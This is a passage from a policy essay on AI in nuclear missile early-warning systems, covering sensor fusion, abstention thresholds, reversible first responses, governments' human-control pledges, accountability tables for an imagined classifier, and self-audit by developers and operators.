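There is good evidence that China wants to fuse its data, but the evidence that it lacks a two-sensor rule is much weaker, because it consists mainly of not finding the rule in published writing. The rule may be absent there because engineers writing in technical journals tend to propose technical remedies, and because China would have reasons to keep its launch procedures secret. Hays missed the term even in the public records of a far more open country. The Jamestown analysts say they cannot judge the question with high confidence.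 They would change their view if they found that fused results were only advisory, that separate algorithms assessed each kind of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more.

The same questions apply to the alert software that the US Defense Innovation Unit was seeking in September 2026, which would also fuse its data. Fusion and dual phenomenology can coexist if the screen shows each sensor's result next to the combined one and officers have to check that the separate results agree.

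### Safeguards for AI models and AI-written text

A model that is unsure could decline to answer and pass the case to a person. This extends the earlier threshold rule, in which p is the probability that the threat is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Let R be the cost of passing a case on, including the delay and the person's own mistakes. Passing it on is better than staying silent if R is less than p × M, and better than raising the alarm if R is less than (1 − p) × F. The model should therefore abstain when

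R / M < p < 1 − R / F.

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a miss 1,000 and referring a case to a person 0.1, the model should refer every case with a probability of a real threat between 0.01 and 90 percent. A developer who made it refer only cases with roughly even odds would let it dismiss many that a person should see.

This rule works only if p is roughly right, and a model can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike its training examples. Designers therefore need a separate test that measures how much an input differs from those examples and makes the model abstain if the difference is too large, so that it doesn't assign a strange object to a familiar class. In an ordinary year with 2,470 harmless events, abstaining on 2 percent of them would give the crew about one extra case a week. But an attack with new missiles and decoys would also differ from the training examples, so the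 model might abstain on everything at once, when the crew had the least time. The screen must also show an abstention as an unresolved case, because showing no alarm would result in a missed warning.

Source tags show where the text in a report came from. Shanahan argues that leaders should require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear planning. With a tag, officers could have seen that a chatbot had helped to write the report on the Chinese ship, though nobody knows whether they would have acted differently. Tags disappear when someone copies a paragraph into a new document, and readers will ignore them if nearly every report has one. A tag would be more useful if it stayed attached to the individual claim and listed the evidence and whoever checked it.

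Human confirmation can stop errors that all these measures miss, but automation bias weakens it, and a person needs independent evidence to do it well. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant at Buckley in 2028 who used to check each warning against the sensor's raw data. New machine-learning tools have made those data inaccessible, and the sergeant has less than two minutes to report. The scenario is fictional, but the design mistake is realistic, and designers can avoid it by keeping the raw data accessible. Hart and Goldwater recommended another kind of independence, in which the command that decides whether an attack is under way stays separate from the command that responds.

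### First responses that people can reverse

Some false alarms will get past every check, so the first response should be one that people can undo. During the false alarm of June 1980, bomber crews started their engines, which they could shut off again. Sending a fighter to look at an unidentified aircraft is also reversible. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide often has no comparable option, which is one reason Patriot false alarms can be so deadly.

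A response that one side can reverse may still alarm the other. If Soviet officers had detected American bombers preparing to take off during a crisis, they might have readied their own forces before the Americans stood down. Automatic steps, such as the airborne command post's takeoff in June 1980, are particularly dangerous because they can go ahead after everyone has recognised the data as false.

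Falcone and colleagues take the idea of a delayed nuclear strike from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander. The delay is meant to make even the gravest response reversible. The strike would go ahead unless the president cancelled it, even if the president died or communications failed.

That last feature means that forces would launch if they heard nothing after a delayed order, whereas normally they would not launch without hearing from command. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy could fake an attack convincingly on several systems, provoke the order, and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They reply that some means of communication would survive because no real attack would have happened. This is plausible for an accident but less reassuring against an enemy skilled enough to fool several systems. The plan would be safer if crews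 also had to confirm nuclear explosions before launching.

### Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have made several commitments about AI and nuclear weapons, mostly about the decision to launch. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in a non-binding statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. India took the same position at the United Nations in October 2026, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*.

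American law has a similar focus. Congress declared in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named as safeguards the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decisions. These safeguards protect the weapons and the orders sent to the forces, but not the warnings from sensors. In the same section, Congress said that AI could help strengthen the security of early-warning networks. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning.

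The following year's act did little to fill the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reviews the act's notable nuclear provisions and mentions none on AI. The act also required the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its efficacy and safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions*. That could improve intelligence warning, but it doesn't limit how the agencies use AI.

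In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable. The order also called for an update to the directive on autonomy in weapon systems (Washington Examiner, *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet*, 2026). That directive may not cover software that only produces warnings.

The main international text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, and urged nuclear states to publish policies saying that these systems will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. The preamble mentions malfunctions, hallucinations and automation bias, but the resolution does not mention early warning. Such resolutions do not bind states.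 The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. On 4 December 2026, the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons did name early-warning systems in their call for human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

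These promises do not prevent a software error from starting a war. Suppose an AI model combines the sensor data and wrongly reports 200 missiles. An officer who cannot see the separate readings passes the report on, and the president alone decides to retaliate. Everyone has kept the Biden–Xi promise, because a human made the decision and people carried it out.

Britain and France have used broader language, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. General Cotton made a similar promise for the United States in 2025. "Informing" could well include early warning, but none of these governments has said what control over a warning requires, and the officer in the example might satisfy the promise just by being there. Governments have also been reluctant to repeat the promise. Shanahan notes that the wording appeared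 in a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI, but that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to process data faster and give leaders more time to think. Higgins makes this case for the United States, where a president may have less than 20 minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and several Chinese analysts cited by Jamestown make it for China. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a warning at a forum on the ban treaty that AI in defence systems could instead leave leaders less time to weigh their options. Higgins partly shares this worry, because governments might use faster warnings to speed up their responses.

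Faster processing can save only the time that processing takes now. Falcone and colleagues allow 30 minutes for an attack by land-based missiles and 5 minutes to launch a response, which leaves 25 for detection, assessment, communication and the decision. If AI cut the sergeant's two-minute assessment in their scenario to the five seconds that the Defense Innovation Unit wants from its software, the president would gain just under two minutes. Intelligence could give much earlier notice, such as if AI detected launchers leaving their garages days before an attack, but such signs are ambiguous.

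Two extra minutes would matter most for missiles that seem to come from a submarine. In Barrett and colleagues' model, a false alarm of this kind has about a 40 percent chance of being unresolved when the leader must decide. If AI provided two extra minutes, that chance would fall to about 23 percent. But if AI also made alarms harder to check, so that resolving one took 7 minutes on average instead of 3.5, the chance would rise to about 48 percent, worse than without AI. The two effects cancel out when resolving an alarm takes about 5.7 minutes on average. A command that wants to claim AI gives it more time should therefore measure how long its crews take to disprove a false alarm, as well as how fast the software raises one.

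## Deciding in advance who answers for the system

Whether a warning system works depends in large part on decisions made long before an alarm sounds, such as which training data to use, where to set the threshold and whether to pay for a second computer. If nobody has recorded who made these decisions, the officer on duty is the only person an investigator is sure to identify. A government can avoid this by settling, before it switches the system on, who makes each decision, who must explain it and what record will prove it.

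Armies need to decide who is accountable in advance more than companies do. A company whose product fails can lose customers and lawsuits, which gives it a reason to find out what went wrong. In a Lawfare article summarised by Daily Planet, Sullivan argues that secrecy and strategic competition weaken such pressures on military AI, and that governments therefore have to build in accountability "upstream", at the design stage.

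### A table for an imagined classifier

Imagine a missile-warning squadron with a learned model that sorts each detection into missile, space launch, debris, fire or "none of these", and attaches a score. A contractor trains the model and delivers a new version every three months. When the score for "missile" passes the threshold, an alert goes to a duty officer, who has two minutes to decide whether to pass it up. A government programme manager buys the software, and a general commands the warning force. Responsibility could be divided like this:

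| Decision | Who decides | Who must explain it | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data train and test the model | Programme manager | Contractor's chief engineer | Dated list of datasets with sources and known gaps, showing which ones the contractor kept back for testing |
| Where to set the threshold | General | General | Signed order with the assumed costs of a false alarm and a miss, the expected rate of each, and the responses an alert permits |
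| Whether to accept the system | General | General, with the test director answering for the results | Signed acceptance listing test results, unsolved faults, permitted uses and an expiry date |
| Whether to install an update | Squadron commander | Contractor's chief engineer for what changed, squadron commander for putting it into service | Version number, results of the old and new versions on the same stored data, time of installation |
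| Whether to pass on an alert | Duty officer | Duty officer for the call, general for the display, the training and the time allowed | Copy of the screen, the raw sensor data within the officer's reach, voice recording, all with times |
| How to keep the logs | Records officer outside the squadron | Records officer | Monthly proof that staff can reconstruct a past alert, and a list of any gaps |

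The duty officer makes only one of the six decisions. The general sets the threshold because weighing false alarms against misses is not an engineering question.

An update can change how often the system gives false alarms even if nobody changes the threshold. Suppose that, in the old version, a cut-off score of 90 percent gave one false alarm per 10,000 harmless events. If the new version is more overconfident, the same cut-off might give one per 2,000. With 2,470 harmless events a year, as in 1980, false alarms would rise from one every four years to more than one a year. Running both versions on ten years of stored data would reveal the change, because the new version would give about 12 false alarms and the old one two or three. The squadron commander should send any such update back to the general, who would have to sign for the new rate or move the threshold.

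Someone should also have to answer for refusals. Under this table, a general who could not get money for a separate test computer, as happened at NORAD before November 1979, would have to list the missing computer among the unsolved faults and sign anyway. The expiry date matters because officers change posts every few years, often before a rare fault appears, and each new general should have to accept or refuse the system.

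The duty officer shouldn't have to keep the log during an alarm. Petrov told interviewers that his superiors had reprimanded him for leaving the log blank during the 1983 alarm, when he had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

Suppose the model scores a foreign space launch as a missile at 96 percent and the duty officer passes the alarm on. The records would help establish who answers for the false alarm. If the old version of the model gets the same launch right, the update is the likely cause. If the list of datasets shows that this type of rocket had never flown when the contractor collected the data, the general has to explain why the acceptance made no provision for new rockets. If the error falls within the rate the general signed for, the general chose to take that risk. If raw radar data that the officer could have opened with one click showed the object heading into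 orbit, the officer has to explain why they passed the alarm on.

### Whether American rules cover warning software

The main American rule on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told officials to review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new version.

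An early-warning classifier that only alerts people most likely falls outside the directive, which excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment they need to be self-sufficient. That definition doesn't seem to cover the sensors that would prompt a nuclear launch, because the missiles can fly without them, though a lawyer could argue that it does.

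The directive would cover the same model inside a Patriot battery, because it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if software finds, tracks or identifies possible targets and points them out to an operator who keeps control of which ones to engage. It probably doesn't cover the model when it is used to warn a president of an attack, even if the model makes the same kind of mistake.

The boundary can also depend on instructions to the crew. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the definition to software that combines sensor data, selects targets and directs weapons. That would close part of the gap, but the software would still have to be capable of selecting and engaging targets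 without further human intervention, so a classifier that only reports would not qualify.

Where it applies, the directive handles acceptance and updates well. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended environment can require new approvals. The military services must also test later changes, monitor the data going into the system and certify that operators are properly trained.

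However, the exemptions are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior approval. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, as long as their intended targets are objects such as missiles. A Patriot guarding an air base in automatic mode would probably qualify, although Patriot crews killed three allied airmen in 2003 when they thought they were firing at missiles. Someone must document why a weapon is exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals for urgent military need.

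Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability. That seems right on one narrow point, because the directive names the officials who approve a weapon but nobody who must explain a failure afterwards. For that, it relies on a general principle, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020, that personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) warned in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* that there is often a gap between stating such goals and putting them into practice.

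The Council on Foreign Relations describes Trump's memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. But the relevant paragraph makes commanders and agency heads accountable only for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Reliability is covered in a separate section, which doesn't name anyone as accountable. The public text also defines "AI incident response", which includes responding to technical malfunctions, but doesn't use the term anywhere else.

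Two other parts of the White House memorandum could matter more for warning software. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which would stop a contractor from quietly changing the classifier. Officials also had 90 days to write a general policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. A responsibility table would fit better in that policy than in a directive about weapons.

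Under a binding Pentagon instruction, developers have had to answer for any code that AI writes for them since 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. These records would document much of an update, but they need not include the data used to train a classifier, and its behaviour depends on those data as well as on its code.

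Practice is uneven even where guidance exists. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a GAO survey, published in October, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but a team that doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system has probably not named a person to do it. GAO's Alissa Czyz noted that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

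### British policy and the lifecycle approach

British rules cover AI in general, not only weapons, so they should apply to a warning classifier. In *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence promised development teams clear frameworks for finding and resolving safety, legal and ethical risks early. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), issued in November 2024, turned the policy into instructions, including one for the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

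The standard in JSP 936 is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. As in the American directive, the word "appropriate" leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it. The British principle of responsibility is more useful. It calls for defined lines of human control, accountability and "risk ownership", as *The UK's AI Principles* explains. Owning a risk means that a particular person has accepted it, as the general in the table does by signing for a rate of false alarms.

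In 2024, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, published *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*. This white paper identifies the technical considerations relevant to human responsibility at each stage of a military system's life. Ariel Conn and Ingvild Bode argued for this approach in a 2025 policy note on establishing responsibility at the early stages. The white paper is not binding, but a buyer could write its framework into a contract.

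The reason for deciding in advance is that later users inherit earlier choices. Heijnen and colleagues (2024) argue that people must secure control of military AI during governance, design and development as well as in operation. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) define responsible military AI by whether people can trace actions and answer for them throughout a system's life, and they insist that these are human actions. In the imagined squadron, the duty officer can't compensate in two minutes for a dataset that contains no submarine launches.

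The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) includes feedback between users and developers after a system enters service in its list of recommended practices. The table would need a seventh row for this feedback. Before the Dhahran attack, nobody had the specific job of turning the Israeli measurements into a safe number of running hours and sending that number to every Patriot battery.

### The dispute over a responsibility gap

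Some philosophers doubt that any division of duties can work for a machine that learns. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the traditional view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and control it. Neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning in use. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible in the traditional sense for some of what they do.

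The imagined classifier fits only part of that description. Nobody can predict how it will score a rocket it has never encountered, or may be able to explain afterwards why it classified the rocket as a missile. But it changes only when the squadron commander installs an update, and stored data give at least a rough idea of how often each version will be wrong. So there may be a gap in responsibility for an individual error, but not for the decision to rely on a model that makes such errors. If the contractor let the model adjust itself to live data, the gap would widen, but someone would have had to approve that too.

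Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar worry to autonomous weapons. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. The programmers can't answer for choices the machine makes from its own experience, particularly if they warned the buyer about its limits. The commander can't fairly answer for them either, since the commander's orders don't determine which target the machine picks. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

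Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than a classifier. As long as a duty officer, several conference calls and a president come between the classifier's output and any nuclear weapon, people still choose whether to kill. Sparrow's argument is stronger if alerts go straight into an automated process, as the Defense Innovation Unit's solicitation allows, and that process fires interceptors at an airliner.

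Critics reply that those who deploy an unpredictable system are responsible for doing so. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, Marcus Schulzke (2013) argues that the chain of command already deals with acts that no single person controls. Commanders can't predict everything their soldiers will do, but they answer for the conditions they send them into. Commanders and developers could share responsibility for machines in a similar way. A general who switches on a system, aware that nobody can predict its errors, knowingly risks other people's lives.

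This seems the better view for the classifier, but it runs into difficulty when the general has done everything right. Suppose the tests were honest, the general signed off on a rate of one false alarm every four years, and in the third year a pilot dies in a hurried take-off after a false alarm. Blaming the general would be unfair. But the general can still explain the choice, have the system corrected and arrange help for the pilot's family, and so remains accountable even though nobody deserves blame. Bridges and aircraft also sometimes fail without anyone being at fault, and engineers do not usually conclude that nobody can answer for them.

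The harder problem is that the general may have signed for an error rate that nobody knows. Three months of service are far too short to confirm a rate of "one every four years". If the other evidence for that rate comes from simulation, an honest general would say so when accepting the system. The general would then answer for relying on a system whose real error rate was uncertain.

### Whether a model that runs as built has failed

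An essay in Just Security argues that "AI systems do not fail", because computers that have no technical fault and have not been hacked follow their programming. On this view, if soldiers kill a child because software labelled a stick as a gun, people are at fault, since the software followed its programming.

This is right about responsibility, since a court-martial can try only people. But a warning system can malfunction even when its software runs exactly as built. The Pentagon's directive defines failure broadly enough to include faulty interaction between people and machines and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A malfunction is also not always someone's fault, as GAO's view of the falling rocket body implies.

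The essay is more persuasive about how responsible people escape blame. An operator who doesn't know the model's hidden assumptions can't be fully to blame. The designers may have legal protection, or the problem may never have appeared in testing. The leaders who chose to use AI are unlikely to face a court martial. The essay calls this an "accountability gap", but it differs from the gap Matthias described because identifiable people made choices they could have explained, and no institution required them to explain. Governments can fix that with rules, including rules on legal liability.

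The essay also argues that users need to understand a system's uncertainties, assumptions and biases. The duty officer might need to know that the classifier was trained on few launches seen through thick cloud. The officer can't learn this during a two-minute alarm, so the general has to make sure that the training covers it and the screen shows it.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation instead of the person. Elish's cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

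The duty officer in the imagined squadron is badly exposed to this. In the earlier worked example, about one alarm in 250 was real. If the officer passes on every alert, nearly all of them will be false, and each false one can look like bad judgement in hindsight. Dismissing every alert would give the officer an excellent record until the day of an attack. It is fairer to judge the officer on whether they followed a sensible procedure with the evidence and time available, and the general chose that procedure.

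Kate Devitt develops the worry in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (Schraagen, 2024) called *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*. Devitt argues that armies may "cook" good people by putting them in positions where they cannot decide well. Blame can also fall too heavily on people further from the screen. Another chapter, by Afonso Seixas Nunes, examines the liability of programmers and designers under the title *Scapegoats!*

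Even given Elish's warning, an officer who had access to contrary radar data and time to check it should have to explain ignoring it. But a responsibility table can itself create a crumple zone if headquarters fills it with the names of junior personnel. The squadron commander can answer for installing an update only if they have the power to refuse it and enough time to test it on stored data. If the general has ordered the new version into service by Friday, the table should list the general as responsible for installing it.

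## Self-audit by the developer and the operator

A responsibility table lists who must explain each decision, but someone still has to produce the records and check that the system works. The contractor that builds the system and the command that runs it do most of this work. Their documented check of their own system is a self-audit. This section again uses the imagined missile classifier and its squadron as the example.

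### Before the system enters service

The audit starts with a statement of permitted use, because no system is safe for every purpose. For the classifier, a good statement names the sensors that may feed it, the regions and missile types the contractor has tested, and the responses an alert may set off. It also lists forbidden uses, such as sending alerts straight to an automated process. A statement such as "supports the missile-warning mission" is too broad for anyone to breach. If the Patriot's statement had set a limit on running hours, the crew at Dhahran could have noticed that they were far beyond it.

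The team then lists the hazards. A common method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part could fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. They often score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to rank the hazards. This ranking can mislead, because a fault that could start a war might score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 while a minor display fault scores 3 × 5 × 4 = 60. A sensible team therefore puts catastrophic hazards at the top regardless of their total score.

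A good entry explains how a fault could affect the person who would act on it. At NORAD in 1980, an entry would have needed to explain that a failed chip could turn a routine test of the communications line into a report of an attack, not just that the chip could fail. A list is inadequate if it covers broken parts but omits misleading screens, tired crews and bad updates, or if a contractor has copied it from its last project.

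Each hazard should have at least one test, with a pass mark that the team sets beforehand. The record has to include every attempt. If a faulty version has a 20 percent chance of passing a test, a contractor who runs the test five times has a 67 percent chance of at least one pass, and a file with only the successful run omits the failures. In its 1985 testimony, GAO blamed NORAD's false warnings on "lax test procedures" as well as on the chip.

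The safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its permitted use. It usually starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until a reader can check the evidence for each. The broad claim for the classifier might be that it is safe to use for alerting a duty officer. This requires false alarms to stay below the rate the general approved, which replays of stored data can support. It also requires the officer to be able to check an alert within two minutes, which needs timed trials with real crews. A good safety case also includes the best argument against its own conclusion and states which findings would overturn it.

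People who already believe that a system is safe tend to write superficial safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, but Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. The contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards unresolved.

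### While the system is running

To replay an event, investigators need the raw sensor data, the exact version of the model, its threshold and output, what the screen showed, and what the crew did, all timestamped by the same clock. For a language model, they also need the user's question, the documents the model retrieved, and every edit made in producing the final report. With such a log, officials could determine whether the chatbot in the Chinese ship case invented a cargo or misread the manifest.

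The log must keep recording when no alarm sounds, because a missed warning produces no alert. Staff can test the log by replaying an ordinary day from months earlier. They can also protect it by storing in each entry a short digital fingerprint of the previous entry. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to recalculate every later fingerprint, and another office holding copies would notice the changes.

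Once the classifier is in service, the squadron compares its behaviour with the safety case's predictions. Counting false alarms is too slow a way to do this. If an overconfident update raised them fivefold, to about 1.2 a year, the squadron would have only about a 35 percent chance of seeing two or more in the following year.

Weaker signals come more often. If one harmless event in 100 normally gets a missile score above 20 percent, the squadron will see about two a month, and a fivefold rise would bring about ten. A rule requiring a review after seven in one month would catch that rise in the first month about 89 percent of the time, and would trigger a review without any rise in only one month in 200. The rule works only if weak signals become more frequent when false alarms do, and the squadron would have to check this on stored data. A good monitoring record shows who received the figures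 and what they did about them, since a dashboard can collect numbers that nobody is required to read.

Near misses need their own record, including those that last only seconds. Hart and Goldwater had to rely on NORAD's estimate, made without records, that its own equipment produced false data two or three times a year. Estimates from memory probably miss some brief events, but even at that rate, a complete log would stay empty for a whole year only about 8 percent of the time, and for two years less than 1 percent of the time. An empty log is therefore more likely to mean that people aren't reporting near misses than that none are happening.

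NORAD investigated the six-second false warning of 28 May 1980 but had no records of earlier cases to compare it with. With such records, engineers might have found the faulty equipment before the false warning of 3 June, if it had also caused some of the earlier cases. People also have to feel safe reporting problems. American aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. NASA receives the reports instead of the regulator, and crews who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

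Finally, the squadron decides in advance when to take the system out of service and what to replace it with. In June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer only after the second alarm, three days after the first. If a rule had required switching to the backup after any unexplained false warning, SAC's crews probably would not have had to start their engines again.

Two false alarms in a year would be a reasonable trigger for withdrawing the classifier, since at the rate the general accepted this would happen by chance in fewer than 3 percent of years. A good withdrawal plan also names an officer who can withdraw the classifier at night without asking permission, and a fallback that the crew has practised with. A plan that allows withdrawal "if performance becomes unacceptable" is too vague, because people would have to argue about what "unacceptable" means during a crisis.

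Developers and operators should also keep a record when they withdraw a system. Veterans Affairs officials retired a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 after deciding that it did not improve enough, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. The article uses the case to show what agencies lose when they fail to record lessons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) called on agencies to collect such lessons and apply them to later purchases.

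### How internal AI audits developed

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, describes how companies can audit their own AI before releasing it. It adapts most of its steps from engineering practice for aircraft, medical devices and other dangerous products. The auditors set the scope, map the people and parts involved, collect documents such as descriptions of the training data, and test the system. They then weigh the remaining risks before the company decides whether to release it. The documents go into a design history file, an idea from medical devices, so that a later reader can trace why the company released the system.

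Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with hypothetical products, so their paper is a proposal and not evidence that such audits prevent failures. They also acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit.

The 2020 framework was mainly a way to stop a bad system before release, but later ones also cover what happens afterwards. GAO (2025) has promoted a framework for federal agencies that runs from design to continuous monitoring, and the US standards institute NIST published a voluntary one in 2023. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, also published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI, and outside firms can certify compliance with it. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is probably the most useful extension for a warning classifier. It is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning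 component, but neither it nor the other methods can determine how many false alarms a general should accept.

### What insiders can and can't check

The people who build and run a warning system can inspect its raw data, know its quirks, and already have security clearances. They can also act quickly. In 1991 the Patriot office released a software correction five days after receiving the Israeli measurements, and an outside body could hardly have assembled a cleared team in that time. If the contractor delivers an update every three months, insiders may be the only people who can check each one before it goes live. Outside auditors and investigators later depend on the records that insiders keep.

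Insiders often have less access than this suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an anonymous site's summary of GAO's October report, says the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency. It also says the Marine Corps had no responsible-AI tools in its classified environment. A developer may understand the model without knowing how the crew uses it, and the operator who sees it in use cannot inspect it. They would have to audit the classifier together, under a contract that requires the developer to share test failures.

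The main argument against self-audit is that honest findings can hurt the people who report them. A programme manager who reports a serious fault delays the programme, a contractor who does so may have to wait for payment, and a squadron commander who records many near misses may look worse than one who records none. Insiders also tend to share assumptions. Patriot officials thought it unusual that the Israelis ran the system for eight hours, and an auditor from the same office would probably have thought so too.

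Even honest auditors may lack the power to change anything. Before November 1979, NORAD's staff had recognised the danger of testing on live computers but could not get the money to remove it. An auditor inside the command should therefore report to someone above the people whose budget or schedule is at stake, and have the authority to stop an update.

Outside pressure seems to help organizations finish defining their own responsibilities. In 2022 the deputy defense secretary ordered a directive to define the responsibilities of the Pentagon's new AI office. It appeared about two years late, several days after the department's inspector general published a report recommending it, according to Federal News Network's *CDAO provides AI implementation plan, policy directive to DoD IG* (2024). In the meantime, the AI office and the chief information officer disagreed about what counted as "digital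 infrastructure" and worried that their duties overlapped. An official in the inspector general's office said its involvement sped up the directive. The official had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim.

### GAO's findings of October 2026

The best recent evidence on how American forces check their own AI is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. GAO is an outside auditor, but much of what it examined was the Pentagon's oversight of itself. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a "Responsible AI" plan with 64 lines of effort, such as appointing people to lead the work and developing tools. In April 2026, 29 were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

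The division that supports this work had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Its council, where the services and agencies compare methods, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of these services and agencies told GAO that they had problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased.

These figures describe central support, not how safe any particular system is. The services and agencies have to carry out most of the plan themselves. Neither three people nor ten could closely examine the 378 AI uses the department reported by February, but a squadron writing its first safety case would have had few experts to ask.

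The same report contains GAO's survey of ten AI projects, each from a different service, agency or command. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor their system, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four officials said their offices had not identified any operational risks, which may be more worrying. Any system that recognises targets or processes surveillance data has some, so either those projects were too new for a hazard list or nobody had made a proper one.

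GAO warned that the survey's findings do not generalise to the whole department. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Officials were also describing their own projects, so the seven who promised monitoring may have been too optimistic. Bot Mutiny's list of the ten organisations includes the Space Force, which runs the missile-warning satellites, but not NORAD or Strategic Command.

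The Pentagon agreed by email to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. Yet officials in the Pentagon's AI office had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. KJZZ reported that the department had made neither change by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication.

Senior officers responsible for AI report on their own work in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Such reports are self-assessments, but publishing them lets readers compare one year's promises with the next year's progress.

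### Self-audit under a speed-first strategy

GAO's survey ended in August 2025, five months before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his AI strategy on 9 January 2026, so it cannot show the strategy's effects. The memo, published under the name of the Department of War (2026), the administration's title for the Pentagon, has the heading "Speed Wins". In it, Hegseth told the forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". For a warning system, the balance between those risks depends on what people will do when they receive an alarm. A single ranking for the whole department can't reflect that, though it may be fair for software that drafts routine letters.

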